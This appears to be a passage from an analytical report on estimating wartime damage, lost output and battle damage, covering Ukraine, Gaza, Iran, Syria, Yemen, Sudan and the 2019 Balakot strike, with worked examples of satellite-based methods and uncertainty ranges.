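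For companies, Andrienko and colleagues use owners' estimates after checking them, or the value of assets in financial statements. They count 100% of that value for a destroyed firm and 40% for a damaged one. Small firms rarely leave such records, so the researchers infer their damage from housing damage in the same region. These inferred losses make up $6 billion of the $18.4 billion in damage to industry, construction and services.

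Poor access to occupied and front-line areas can bias the estimate in either direction. Where inspectors cannot go, the researchers use indirect methods and assumptions about the extent of damage, which could be too high. They put housing damage in occupied Sievierodonetsk at 90%, whereas UNOSAT's analysts had marked only about 24% of the city's buildings as damaged in the labels that Ballinger used. Those labels date from earlier in the war and miss much façade damage, which may explain part of the nearly fourfold gap, but nobody independent can inspect the city. Many damaged factories and cultural sites in occupied areas are never listed, so the researchers think the true totals for those categories are higher.

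Revisions to old data also make the growth rate misleading. The Kyiv School's total rose by $27.7 billion from the end of 2024, compared with $19 billion in the joint series up to December 2025. The researchers say the largest percentage increases came partly from reassessing earlier damage. The 67% rise for education therefore does not show that Russia attacked schools more often.

### Iran's missing calculation

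Hussain (2026), in *Iran survived 3 months of war. Can it survive the aftermath?*, put Iran's "damage bill" at an estimated $270 billion, or 73% of its 2025 GDP. In August, Knox (2026), in *Iranian experts estimate economic losses from Operation Epic Fury at $280 billion*, attributed the $280 billion figure to Iranian experts and "municipal figures". No method for either estimate, such as a count of assets or a list of prices, appears to have been published.

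Without a stated method, it is unclear whether the numbers measure damage, as Hussain writes, or economic losses, as Knox's headline says. City governments could plausibly count damaged homes, but they would be an odd source for lost oil exports.

Housing can account for very little of the $270 billion total. The Red Crescent estimated that about 100,000 homes were damaged. Even if all of them had been destroyed and each had cost $100,000 to replace, the bill would be $10 billion, less than 4% of the total. Most were lightly damaged. Under the rule used in Gaza, the 39,585 damaged homes in Tehran would cost as much as about 10,400 destroyed ones, and nearly two thirds of that cost would be for broken windows and other minor damage.

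The rest would have to come from the steel mills, petrochemical plants, ports and energy grids that the US and Israel bombed. The Kyiv School puts four years of damage to Ukraine's transport, energy and industry at about $79 billion, so it is hard to believe that forty days of bombing did more than three times as much physical damage in Iran. The Iranian totals make more sense if they include lost income, perhaps also from the two-month US naval blockade that followed. If so, they should be compared with Ukraine's combined damage and losses of $862 billion.

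### Claims, talks and the case for ranges

An argument about who pays can depend on whether people count damage, losses or needs. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. That would cover all the physical damage in the fifth assessment, but only about half of the needs. The assessment also suggests that private investors, rather than donors, could meet up to 40% of the needs if Ukraine makes the right reforms.

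A national total differs from a compensation claim because a claims body has to examine individual losses. The 2025 Gaza assessment notes that governments do not normally compensate private damage and losses, and its estimate of housing needs covers a core home, not what each family lost. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, collects claims and supporting evidence from owners. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a UN commission received claims for about $352 billion and awarded about $52 billion, or 15%. An aggregate estimate can help a claims body plan its work and spot implausible claims, but it can't show that a particular flat was destroyed or who destroyed it.

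Campaigners and diplomats also give the totals different meanings when they repeat them. Oxfam America's *Building Gaza Anew* (2026) labels the $71.4 billion of needs "cost to rebuild", although the figure includes food aid and health services. The EU and UN's *Final Gaza Rapid Damage and Needs Assessment estimates $71.4 billion* (2026) presents the assessment as a basis for planning under the Security Council resolution on Gaza's future. UN experts quoted by YubaNet (2026) objected that the report was "shockingly silent" on the political conditions for rebuilding, above all an end to the occupation. Hussain cites Iran's damage bill while asking whether economic ruin could achieve what sanctions had not, and an Iranian negotiator could use the same number to demand reparations.

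All these users would be better served by ranges. If every input in the neighbourhood example were at its low value, apart from the rule for counting homes, the damage would be $29 million, and if every input were at its high value it would be $105 million. Errors seldom all point the same way. If they are independent, their percentages combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(20² + 14² + 30²) ≈ 39%

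This gives a range of about $36 million to $81 million around a central estimate of $58.2 million. Publishing only the central estimate suggests that it is accurate to the nearest $100,000.

The assessments include a general disclaimer about accuracy, but it does not show whether a donor should expect an error of 5% or 50%. A range should also separate shared errors from independent ones. If Gaza's unit costs were 20% too high in both 2025 and 2026, both damage totals would be 20% too high, but the 18% increase between them would be correct. Trends can therefore be more reliable than levels if the estimators keep the same method, but they did not always do so in Gaza and Ukraine.

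Officials can argue that a budget needs one number rather than a range, but publishing a central estimate with the range would provide one. They can also argue that claimants will quote the top of any range and those who have to pay will quote the bottom. That concern is real, but single totals have not prevented selective quotation either, since each side can already choose between the figures for damage, losses and needs.

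## Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Sudan: estimating lost output from night lights and farmland

An undamaged factory can produce nothing if its workers have fled or the nearest port has closed. The joint assessments estimate the value of such losses sector by sector, largely from forecasts. Economists have also tried to estimate total output directly, using satellite observations of night lights and crops made during the war.

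### From light to GDP

Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, compared light with official GDP in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. Their satellite data graded every pixel, less than a square kilometre in size, from 0 (dark) to 63. They fitted this equation:

ln(GDP) = 0.277 × ln(light) + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect absorbs lasting differences between countries, such as how brightly they light their streets. The year effect absorbs global booms and changes of satellite. The elasticity of 0.277 means that when a country's light grows by 1%, its GDP tends to grow by about 0.28%.

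If a country's light falls by 40%, the logarithm of its light changes by −0.511. Multiplying that by the elasticity of 0.277 gives −0.142, a 13% fall in GDP. The elasticity has a standard error of 0.031, so its 95% range is 0.216 to 0.338, and the estimated fall in GDP ranges from 10.5% to 15.9%.

This range covers only the uncertainty about the average relation between light and GDP, and the error for a single country can be much larger. Light explains only about 21% of the variation in GDP that remains after removing country and year effects. During the 1998 financial crisis, Indonesia's light fell by 6%. The elasticity alone would imply a 1.7% fall in GDP, but measured GDP fell by 13%. Henderson and colleagues found no general tendency for light to respond less to slumps than to booms, but they still consider it best suited to measuring long-term growth.

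They also show why the elasticity is so small. It equals the share of the variation in light that comes from income, divided by β, the percentage by which light grows when income grows by 1%. If light grew one for one with income, but income caused only 28% of the variation in light, the elasticity would be 0.28. Anything else that changes light, such as a failing power grid, lowers that share, so an elasticity estimated in peacetime may not hold in a war.

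### Syria and Yemen

The World Bank's *Syria Economic Monitor* of 2022 used 28 years of Syrian data to estimate an elasticity of 0.726. This is more than two and a half times Henderson's estimate of 0.277 and far outside its 95% range, although the World Bank describes it as slightly higher and within that range. One likely reason for the difference is that a regression on a single country can't include year effects. Syria's light and GDP both climbed steadily until 2010, and the shared trend can raise the estimate. *Syria in the Dark* (Giovannetti and Perra, 2020) instead estimated the relation across 13 countries in the Middle East and North Africa.

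In a version of the regression without logarithms, the World Bank also found that each unit of light was associated with about half as much GDP after the war began as before. The Bank suggests that the collapse of oil output may explain this, or that official GDP missed part of the contraction. If the pre-war relation between light and GDP still held, the economy shrank more between 2010 and 2017 than Syrian statistics show.

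Using the elasticity of 0.726, the World Bank estimated GDP growth of 3.7% in 2019, 1.3% in 2020 and −2.1% in 2021. The 2021 estimate corresponds to a fall in light of about 2.9%, which would imply a fall in GDP of only 0.8% under the global elasticity.

The choice matters even more when light changes sharply. *Syria and surrounding region nighttime lights, October 2025*, an online analysis, puts Syria's growth in 2025 at 5% to 14%, depending on the elasticity. A 20% rise in light would produce almost exactly this range with the two elasticities above. The analysis also lists much lower estimates from other methods, 0.3% from the Syrian Center for Policy Research and 1% from the World Bank. Syria's power stations began receiving more foreign gas that year, so much of the new light may simply come from longer hours of electricity.

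In *Assessing Oil and Non-Oil GDP Growth from Space*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Debbich (2019) used night lights to estimate that Yemen's GDP fell by 24% over 2015–17, or by 34% at most. Yemen's planning ministry put the fall higher, at about 50%.

Debbich added a second satellite measurement, the heat from gas flares at oil fields. Before the war, flares produced up to 40% of Yemen's light, while oil made up less than 10% of its GDP. If oil production alone had stopped, light would have fallen by up to 40% but GDP by less than 10%. By measuring the flares separately, Debbich estimated that oil output fell by 72% and the rest of the economy by 21%.

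The main weakness is again the elasticity. Debbich let it shrink as a country becomes more fragile, according to an index on which Yemen scores around 110:

elasticity = 0.305 − 0.002 × fragility score

For Yemen this gives about 0.085, less than an eighth of the World Bank's figure for Syria. Because the paper rounds the 0.002, the unrounded result could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.14. Debbich also had to correct for a false surge in recorded light in 2017. The ministry's figure is no more certain, because officials could not survey the whole country. The model also suggests that they had overstated GDP even before the war. The two estimates do not settle whether Yemen lost a quarter or half of its output.

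### Ukraine: adding tweets and searches

Ukraine's statistics office stopped collecting most economic data when Russia invaded in February 2022. In *The Warcast Index*, Constantinescu, Kappner and Szumilo (2024) instead used night lights, the number of geotagged tweets containing a picture or video, and Google searches on 30 topics such as "washing machine" and "emigration". They fitted these to the annual GDP of Ukraine's regions for 2014–2020, then used monthly data to estimate output in 2022.

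| | Lights | Twitter | Google | All three | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated growth in 2021 (official: 3.5%) | 14.3% | −2.1% | −0.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| March 2022 compared with 2021 | −54% | +4% | −5% | −30% | −17% |
| Typical error for 2012–13, in logarithms | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

*From Constantinescu and colleagues. The random forest is a machine learning model that uses the same data; the other columns are regressions.*

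Night lights can understate economic activity because curfews darken a city that is still working, while Twitter photographs can overstate it because a picture of a wrecked street counts the same as one of a restaurant meal. Combining the sources therefore removes some of the error. In the last row, the error of 0.34 for lights alone means that those estimates were typically off by 30–40%, compared with about 7% for all three sources together.

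The combined model has about 100 parameters and only 175 observations, so its nearly perfect fit to past data is weak evidence that it works. Combining sources also helps only if their errors are unrelated. The errors of the Twitter and Google models had a correlation of 0.04 in the years used for fitting, but 0.69 in 2012–13, before Russia's first invasion. Constantinescu and colleagues chose those years to test the model across a major shock, the kind of event the index is needed for.

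Official accounts published later show that GDP was 14.6% lower than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2022 and 36.6% lower in the second, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *State Statistics Service revises GDP dynamics for 2022…* For the first quarter, the index is fairly close. If January and February were normal and March was down by 30%, the quarter was down by about 10%.

The index matches the official figures poorly for the second quarter. It shows a partial recovery in April, and by May activity was only about 15% below its 2021 level. Even if April had been as bad as March and June no better than May, the index would show a 20% fall for the quarter, compared with the official 37%. Some of the gap arises because the index includes areas that Russia occupied in 2022, while the official figures leave them out. The index's −30% for March is close to the official −28.8% for the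 whole year only by coincidence, since the two cover different periods.

Beering (2025), in *Applying Very High Resolution Satellite Imagery in Nowcasting*, counted vehicles in sharp daytime images of Kyiv, a measure that, unlike night lights, doesn't depend on the power grid. The counts fell with the city's economy after the invasion, but mainly because residents had left. Vehicle counts can't show whether a city's people have become poorer or are earning a living elsewhere.

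### When a power cut looks like a slump

The satellite now used for most of this work passes over at about 1:30 a.m. If a city has no power between midnight and 6 a.m. on 20 nights out of 30, its average light for the month falls by two thirds, even if its shops and factories work normally by day. The estimated fall in output would be 26% using the global elasticity and 55% using the Syrian one, although the city has lost almost no output.

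Kharkiv is a real example of this. Pasricha's *Visualizing Effects of Wartime Destruction on Ukranian Energy Grids* describes a Bloomberg analysis in which the city's light fell by 94% between autumn 2021 and autumn 2024. Nearly 38% of its power stations stood within 200 metres of confirmed damage. Applied to that fall in light, the two elasticities would imply that output fell by 54% and 87%. Kharkiv had lost businesses and residents, but more than a million people still lived there, and an economy 87% smaller could hardly have supported them.

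Light and output also diverged at the national level. The Payne Institute's *Prolonged Dimming of Ukrainian Urban Illumination* followed 47 cities that mostly stayed dim through 2023, but Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's GDP growth in Q2, 2023 y-o-y is 19.5%* (2023) reported that official GDP in the second quarter of that year was 19.5% higher than a year earlier. *Shedding light on the Russia-Ukraine War*, by Hande, Patnaik and colleagues, found that Ukraine's light had fallen by half compared with 2022. Applying the global elasticity gives a 17% fall in GDP. That estimate is plausible if the starting point is the eve of the invasion, but it has the wrong sign if the starting point is the 2022 average, because official GDP grew in both 2023 and 2024.

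Other wartime changes also distort the relation between night lights and output. Fuel shortages shut down the generators that replace a broken grid, and residents black out their windows against air raids. Many Yemeni households switched to solar panels, which can run a shop's refrigerator by day and a few lamps in the evening while the street stays dark. Burning buildings and oil depots add light, making a region look more economically active.

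Night lights also dim when people flee. RFE/RL's *Darkness Of The Donbas* (2026) attributes the darkness in eastern Ukraine to both power cuts and depopulation, and the images alone can't separate the two. In Russian-held Crimea, RFE/RL links the darkness to Ukrainian drone attacks on the electricity network. An economist who estimated output from the lights in both regions would treat a temporary power failure and a lasting loss of population as the same economic loss.

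### Fields that nobody planted

Night lights are least informative where most people farm. Henderson and colleagues found no recorded light on more than 99% of the land in Madagascar and Mozambique. Much of Sudan is similarly dark, so a national index of its light would largely reflect changes in Khartoum, where war broke out in April 2023, and would be a poor measure of the harvest. Researchers use daytime images to estimate the harvest instead.

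Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, which satellites also record. The usual measure of greenness is:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

A wheat field in May that reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light has an NDVI of 0.8, while bare soil that reflects 25% and 20% has an NDVI of 0.11. An abandoned field soon turns green with weeds, so researchers need images from throughout the year to tell it from a sown one. A sown field's NDVI is typically low at planting, rises rapidly as the crop grows, and drops suddenly at harvest. Researchers train a classifier on the yearly NDVI curves of fields whose crop they know, then use it to label the remaining fields. A field without such a curve may only be lying fallow for a season, so they need several years of images to call it abandoned. As in damage mapping, mislabeling even a small share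 of the many planted fields can make the estimate of abandoned land too high.

NASA Harvest, the US space agency's food-monitoring programme, estimated in 2023 that the war had led farmers to abandon 2.1–2.8 million hectares in Ukraine, or 6.5–8.5% of its cropland. Mines keep surveyors out of many of these fields, so researchers have to check most labels near the front against sharper images. They can also use harvest totals as an indirect check. For 2022 the programme estimated Ukraine's wheat crop at 26.6 million tonnes, including 5.8 million on land outside government control. The remaining 20.8 million tonnes is very close to the official figure of just under 21 million for government-held land. This agreement supports the national total, although errors in area and yield could have cancelled out.

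More cropland does not always mean more food. For Yemen, the World Bank's *Using geospatial data and modeling to show the economic impact of conflict* reports initial models in which the area under qat, a cash crop chewed as a mild stimulant, had grown by more than 40% since 2016.

The hardest part is estimating how much of a bad harvest the war caused. Syria's wheat crop fell from 2.8 million tonnes in 2020 to about 1.05 million in 2021, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) cited by the World Bank. Fighting had eased by then, and the main causes were a severe drought and a shortage of seed, fertiliser and other supplies. In Sudan, the FAO put the cereal harvest at 4.1 million tonnes in 2023, 46% less than the year before. It rose to 6.7 million in 2024 after good rains, although the war continued and had become worse in some regions.

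### What would have happened without the war

One way to separate the effects of war from those of weather is difference-in-differences, which compares changes in places that had the same weather. Suppose the share of fields planted falls from 90% to 60% in a district with fighting, and from 88% to 80% in a quiet district nearby with the same rainfall and prices. The estimated loss from the fighting is the 30-point fall in the first district minus the 8-point fall in the second, or 22 percentage points. This assumes that without the fighting the share would have changed by the same amount in both districts.

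*The Cost of Industrial Destruction* (Mikula and Sabatini, 2026) applies a version of this design to 29 large Russian oil refineries, 22 of which Ukraine hit directly between June 2022 and May 2026. Light around the refineries fell after a strike. In the same test, there was no comparable fall around 106 other targets of long-range strikes, so general wartime disruption is an unlikely explanation. But refineries and their flares are very bright, so part of the lost light may come from the plants rather than the surrounding economy.

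Comparisons within a country miss any harm that also reaches districts away from the fighting. Michelangeli and Türk (2026), in *Uneven Resilience and Recovery During War*, found that Ukrainian towns near the fighting lost much more light than others, and that the extra loss largely disappeared beyond about 50 kilometres. Their model includes year effects, which remove anything that affected all towns alike in a given year, such as a national power shortage or the closure of the Black Sea ports. The result therefore shows how much worse off towns near the front were than distant ones, but not whether the distant ones were also harmed.

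*Quantifying war-induced crop losses in Ukraine in near real time* (Deininger, Ali and colleagues, 2023) used satellite crop maps of some 10,000 village councils to estimate that the war reduced Ukraine's winter crop area in 2022 from 9.35 million hectares to 8.38 million. Direct effects of the fighting explained only 14% of the shortfall. Some of the rest may be due to high fertiliser prices or poor sowing weather rather than the war, because farmers had sown those crops in autumn 2021, months before the invasion.

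To estimate a whole country's loss, economists need to compare it with something outside it. In the synthetic control method, they use a weighted average of other countries, choosing weights that add up to 1 and make this synthetic country resemble the real one before the war. If the synthetic country is 50% country A, 30% country B and 20% country C, and these later grow by 20%, 10% and 5%, it grows by 14%.

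The World Bank estimated what Syria's GDP would have been without the war, using data from 1995 to 2019 and matching countries on factors such as investment, education, trade and the size of farming and industry. Its estimate for 2019 was $38.6 billion in 2015 prices. Actual GDP was $16.3 billion, so the war had reduced that year's output by an estimated 58%. Comparing 2019 with 2010 gives a smaller loss of 52%, because it leaves out the growth expected over those nine years without the war.

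The method assumes that the war did not affect the countries in the mixture. The World Bank estimates that the war cut growth by 1.7 percentage points a year in Lebanon and 1.6 in Jordan. A synthetic Syria made partly of Lebanon would therefore be too poor and would understate the loss, so the World Bank excluded countries that the conflict had significantly affected. The method also assumes that, without the war, no other large shock would have hit Syria alone and the mixture would have kept resembling Syria for nine years after the matching period.

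Nobody can check how fast Syria would have grown without the war, and the estimated loss is sensitive to that assumption. The World Bank's figures imply growth of about 1.4% a year, partly because the estimate allows for slow growth across the region. At 3% a year, GDP would have reached about $44 billion in 2019, and the loss that year would be $28 billion instead of $22 billion. The $16.3 billion figure for actual GDP is also uncertain, because it comes from official statistics that may have understated the collapse, judging by the night lights.

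## Iran, India and Pakistan: damage estimates in decisions to strike again or stop

A commander has to decide within hours or days whether to bomb a target again, whereas economists can correct an estimate of lost output years after a war. The commander bases that decision largely on battle damage assessment, the armed force's own judgement of what its strikes achieved.

US doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three phases. Analysts first establish whether the weapon hit and what physical damage it did, often from a single source such as cockpit video. They then add satellite images, intercepted communications and other intelligence to judge whether the target can still function. Last, they assess the wider system, such as an air-defence network or a missile force. The first assessment can be ready within hours, but the last may take weeks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the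 method in a standing instruction, on which the Joint Targeting School bases its course.

After any phase, analysts may recommend another strike, depending on the damage and the commander's aim. A few craters may be enough to close a runway for a day, but repair crews can fill craters overnight, so analysts will probably recommend striking again if the aim was to close it for a month.

### Survivors on the list of destroyed targets

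Suppose an air force attacks 100 missile launchers and destroys 70. Its assessors correctly report 90% of the destroyed launchers as destroyed, but they also mistakenly report 30% of the surviving launchers as destroyed.

| | Reported destroyed | Reported surviving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really destroyed | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Really surviving | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The reported total of 72 destroyed launchers is close to the true total of 70, but 9 of those 72 can still fire, and 7 of the 28 listed for another strike are already destroyed. If the air force attacks all 28 again with the same success rate, it will destroy about 15 of the 21 working launchers on the list. About 6 on the list will survive, along with the 9 wrongly counted as destroyed. More strikes on the listed launchers can't reduce the number of survivors below 9 unless someone rechecks the launchers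 reported destroyed.

The problem is worse for targets that are hard to destroy. If only 30 of the 100 launchers were destroyed and the assessors made errors at the same rates, they would report 48 as destroyed, and 21 of those (44%) would have survived. The problem is probably worse still for deep bunkers, because assessors can see little of them.

A commander might reasonably strike some "destroyed" targets again. Suppose a surviving launcher would do $40 million of harm. If a launcher reported destroyed has a one-in-eight chance of having survived, a second strike with the 70% success rate would prevent an average of $3.5 million of harm. That would justify a strike costing $3 million but not one costing $5 million. This calculation leaves out any civilians a needless strike would kill, and when bombs are scarce they are worth well more than their price.

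### How a wrong estimate can keep a war going

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war is destructive and some settlement would usually leave both sides better off. One reason he gave is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is that one side may not trust the other to keep a deal.

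A damage estimate affects what each side expects from further fighting. Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100, and whoever wins the war takes all of it:

least A will accept = A's estimate of its own chance of winning − A's cost of fighting

most B will offer = B's estimate of A's chance of winning + B's cost of fighting

If A puts its chance of winning at 60%, B puts A's chance at 50%, and fighting would cost each of them 10, A will accept anything above 50 and B will offer up to 60, so they can settle. If A then overestimates the damage its bombers have done and raises its estimate to 80%, it will insist on at least 70, and the war continues. If B made the same mistake and also put A's chance at 80%, it would offer up to 90, so an error that both sides share does not block a deal. A deal fails when their estimates differ too much, which can also happen when B underestimates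 the damage it has suffered, for instance because its officers hide their losses.

In this model, if A underestimates the damage, a settlement becomes easier because A asks for less. In practice, an underestimate can also prolong a war. The air force keeps bombing wrecks, and leaders who believe the enemy has kept most of its missiles may doubt any promise not to use them and prefer to keep fighting while they have the advantage. An overestimate can also either prolong or shorten a war. A government that believes it has won may stop, though the pause may be short if the surviving launchers then fire.

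### Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025

On the night of 21–22 June 2025, US bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Iran's enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Within hours, President Trump said Iran's key enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". Experts thought it was too soon to know (Jacobson, 2025, *Are Iranian nuclear sites ‘obliterated,’ as Donald Trump said*), and very different estimates followed.

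| Date in 2025 | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | US Defense Intelligence Agency | programme set back by less than six months |
| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | ability to build weapons set back by many years |
| Late June | Director of the CIA | several key facilities destroyed, with years needed to rebuild |
| 2 July | Pentagon spokesman | one to two years |
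| 17 July (reported) | Later US assessment | up to two years at Fordow, but perhaps only months at the other two sites |

The Defense Intelligence Agency based its report on a battle damage assessment by US Central Command, one source told CNN. The agency produced the report in about a day without consulting the other US intelligence agencies, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*. Its analysts had evidence for the first of the three phases, an initial look at physical damage, but were already drawing a conclusion about Iran's whole nuclear programme.

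A senior official at the agency called the assessment preliminary and "low confidence" in Nextgov's *US strikes didn't fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025), and added that nobody had yet been able to examine the sites. To intelligence analysts, low confidence means that the evidence is thin, not that the conclusion is probably false. The White House nevertheless called the assessment "flat-out wrong", arguing that 14 such bombs, perfectly aimed, could only mean total obliteration. That argument assumes the weapons worked as expected, which a damage assessment is meant to check.

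The optimistic estimates also had weaknesses. The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025) noted that the Pentagon spokesman gave no evidence for the estimate of "one to two years". The CIA's director cited a "historically reliable" source but did not say which facilities were destroyed.

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Iran might need years to rebuild Fordow and still be able to enrich uranium somewhere else within months. Vice President Vance used another standard, under which the condition of the buildings hardly matters. In Price, Jalonick and colleagues' *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear…* (2025), he argues that the programme was obliterated even if Iran still had its enriched uranium, provided it could no longer enrich that uranium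 further and turn it into a weapon.

### What the images could not show underground

Satellite images of Fordow after the strike showed holes where the bombs had entered the mountain and tunnel entrances blocked with earth. The satellite company Maxar had photographed trucks and bulldozers at the site on 19 June, and its later images showed that Iran had sealed the tunnels with dirt itself before the attack. An analyst who had only an old image and one from after the strike could easily have concluded that the bombs had blocked the entrances.

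Experts could not see the centrifuges and had to infer their condition. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), judged that those at Fordow were no longer working, because centrifuges are very sensitive to vibration. The Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly thought that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because a centrifuge can be intact but not work, and Iran had centrifuges in other places.

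The uranium was even harder to trace. Price and colleagues put Iran's stock enriched to 60% at about 409 kilograms, while Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) gives a later IAEA figure of 440.9 kilograms. A bomb requires roughly 42 kilograms of this material, enriched further, so either amount would be enough for about ten. The uranium fits in canisters that a truck can carry. Some experts thought the trucks at Fordow had taken it away, while Maxar believed at least some of them were carrying dirt. No estimate of damage to the buildings could settle whether the uranium had been moved.

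*New U.S. Assessment Finds American Strikes Destroyed Only One of Three…* (Lubold, Kube and colleagues, July 2025) reported that US analysts now considered Fordow largely destroyed but the other two sites less badly damaged. This contradicts the first report's finding that Fordow's underground structure had survived, but it supports the early doubts that the strikes had obliterated the programme as a whole.

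Inspectors could have tested these findings, but Iran had still not let them return to the bombed sites by 19 November 2026, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before Israel's first attack in June 2025, but nobody can assess any damage to it without knowing where it is. *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (The National, 2026) reports that the IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

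Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no evidence Iran had repaired the damaged facilities. This is useful evidence about the known sites, but little can be inferred from it about hidden ones. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the war that began in February 2026 brought new strikes on nuclear sites. An inspection may therefore come too late to settle the argument over the damage done in 2025, because inspectors would have to work out which strikes caused which damage.

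The estimates entered discussions about striking Iran again. Lubold and colleagues reported that the US and Israel were considering further attacks on the two less damaged sites if Iran refused to negotiate. Trump had rejected a military plan for more comprehensive strikes, according to Reuters' *US strikes destroyed only one of three Iranian nuclear sites* (2025). His public claim that the sites were completely destroyed may have discouraged new strikes for a time, because it made them hard to explain. Bombing resumed in 2026, but the US and Israel had other aims in that war, so this does not prove that a damage estimate caused it.

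The public record does not show that any machine learning output shaped these estimates. The published accounts mention satellite images, intercepted communications, informants and Central Command's assessment. Analysts may have used software to sort images without this becoming public, because the full assessments are secret.

### Iran's missiles, 2026

After the first forty days of the 2026 war, officials and intelligence agencies disagreed about Iran's missiles in much the same way. On 9 March Trump said they were "down to a scatter". On 8 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the campaign had made Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come".

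That same month, US officials told *The Wall Street Journal* that the war had cut Iran's missile stock by about half. Ynetnews reported that more than 1,000 of roughly 2,500 medium-range missiles remained. By early May, secret US assessments were that Iran still had about 70% of its missiles and 70% of its mobile launchers, according to *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a *New York Times* article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

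Trump himself said in May that Iran had 18% of its missiles left. On 5 June he raised the figure to "21, 22 percent", in a week when Iran had fired dozens of missiles at its neighbours, according to AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*. He didn't say how any of these percentages were calculated or how many missiles Iran had started with. In November, US officials told the *Journal* that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. This too was a low-confidence estimate, because it is hard to track which missiles are in storage and which are ready to launch, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) explains.

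Nobody outside Iran knows how many missiles it had before the war, a number needed to compare the percentages with the November count. According to DW, the Israeli military reportedly put it at about 2,500, while some independent experts put it as high as 6,000.

| Assumed pre-war stock | 22% of it (Trump, June) | 70% of it (US agencies, May) | 1,500–2,500 as a share of it (US agencies, November) |
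|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 550 | 1,750 | 60–100% |
| 3,000 | 660 | 2,100 | 50–83% |
| 6,000 | 1,320 | 4,200 | 25–42% |

The US estimates are more plausibly based on a pre-war stock of 2,500 missiles than on one of 6,000. If Iran had 2,500, the agencies' May and November estimates agree well, and Trump's figure is far too low. If it had 6,000, Trump's figure is close to the bottom of the November range, but the agencies' estimates conflict unless Iran used or lost many missiles over the summer.

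News reports often described the November estimate as "half" of the pre-war arsenal, as in i24NEWS's headline *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026). Ynet's Hebrew account quotes Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, as reasoning that even 1,500 missiles would be more than half of the estimated earlier stock. This is true if the pre-war stock was below 3,000. The estimates may also cover different weapons. The May figure includes cruise missiles, the April figure of 1,000 covers only medium-range missiles, and Ynet lists short-range missiles separately from the November total.

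### Sealed in, then dug out

The early optimism most likely came from how the US attacked the underground sites. It had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so commanders often chose to block the entrances instead of destroying what was inside. An assessor may reasonably count a missile behind a collapsed tunnel entrance as out of action, but it can be fired again once a bulldozer has cleared the entrance, which takes a few weeks.

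This could in principle reconcile the two sets of figures. If Iran had 2,500 missiles before the war, 1,750 survived and 1,200 of those were stuck underground, then 70% of the prewar stock had survived but only 22% was usable. That might have been roughly true in April. But by early May, US agencies judged that Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites and that these were at least partly operational. Trump gave the 22% figure a month later, so even if it had once described the usable stock, it was probably out of date.

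The US assessments found that Iran had restored access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Some accounts overstated this recovery. Small Wars Journal (2026), for example, wrote that Iran had "rebuilt" the sites, although clearing an entrance is much easier than rebuilding a base.

According to Ynet, the November estimate influenced the Trump administration's internal debate about resuming the attack, but it is not obvious in which direction. A large surviving stock gives a government more reason to strike and also more reason to fear retaliation. The agencies could not say which end of the range, 1,500 or 2,500 missiles, to believe. A planner would need to know, because if defenders fired two Patriot interceptors at each incoming missile, the extra 1,000 missiles would require 2,000 more interceptors, or about three years of production at the current 650 a year.

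Trump may have judged Iran's strength correctly when bargaining, even though his public figures differed from the agencies'. He had access to their secret assessments, and his public numbers may have been for voters. But Iran's leaders had to guess which numbers he believed. If they thought he believed the public ones, they had a reason to fire more missiles to prove him wrong.

As with the nuclear sites, the public record does not show that machine learning influenced any of these numbers. The *New York Times* account mentions satellite images and "other surveillance technologies" without naming a model, and Trump gave no source.

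### Balakot, 2019

In both Iranian cases, the pessimistic estimates came mainly from secret intelligence. In two clashes between India and Pakistan, outsiders used commercial satellite images to contradict the governments. If disagreement about damage prolongs wars, such images should calm a crisis by giving both sides the same facts.

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India responded on 26 February by bombing a religious school near Balakot in Pakistan, which it described as a militant training camp. India's foreign secretary said the strike had killed "a very large number" of militants, and the president of the ruling party later spoke of more than 250. Pakistan said the bombs had hit trees on an empty hillside.

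Images from Planet Labs and other companies supported Pakistan's account of the buildings. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found impact marks among the trees but no visible damage to the school. In early March Reuters published a sharper Planet Labs image showing at least six buildings still standing.

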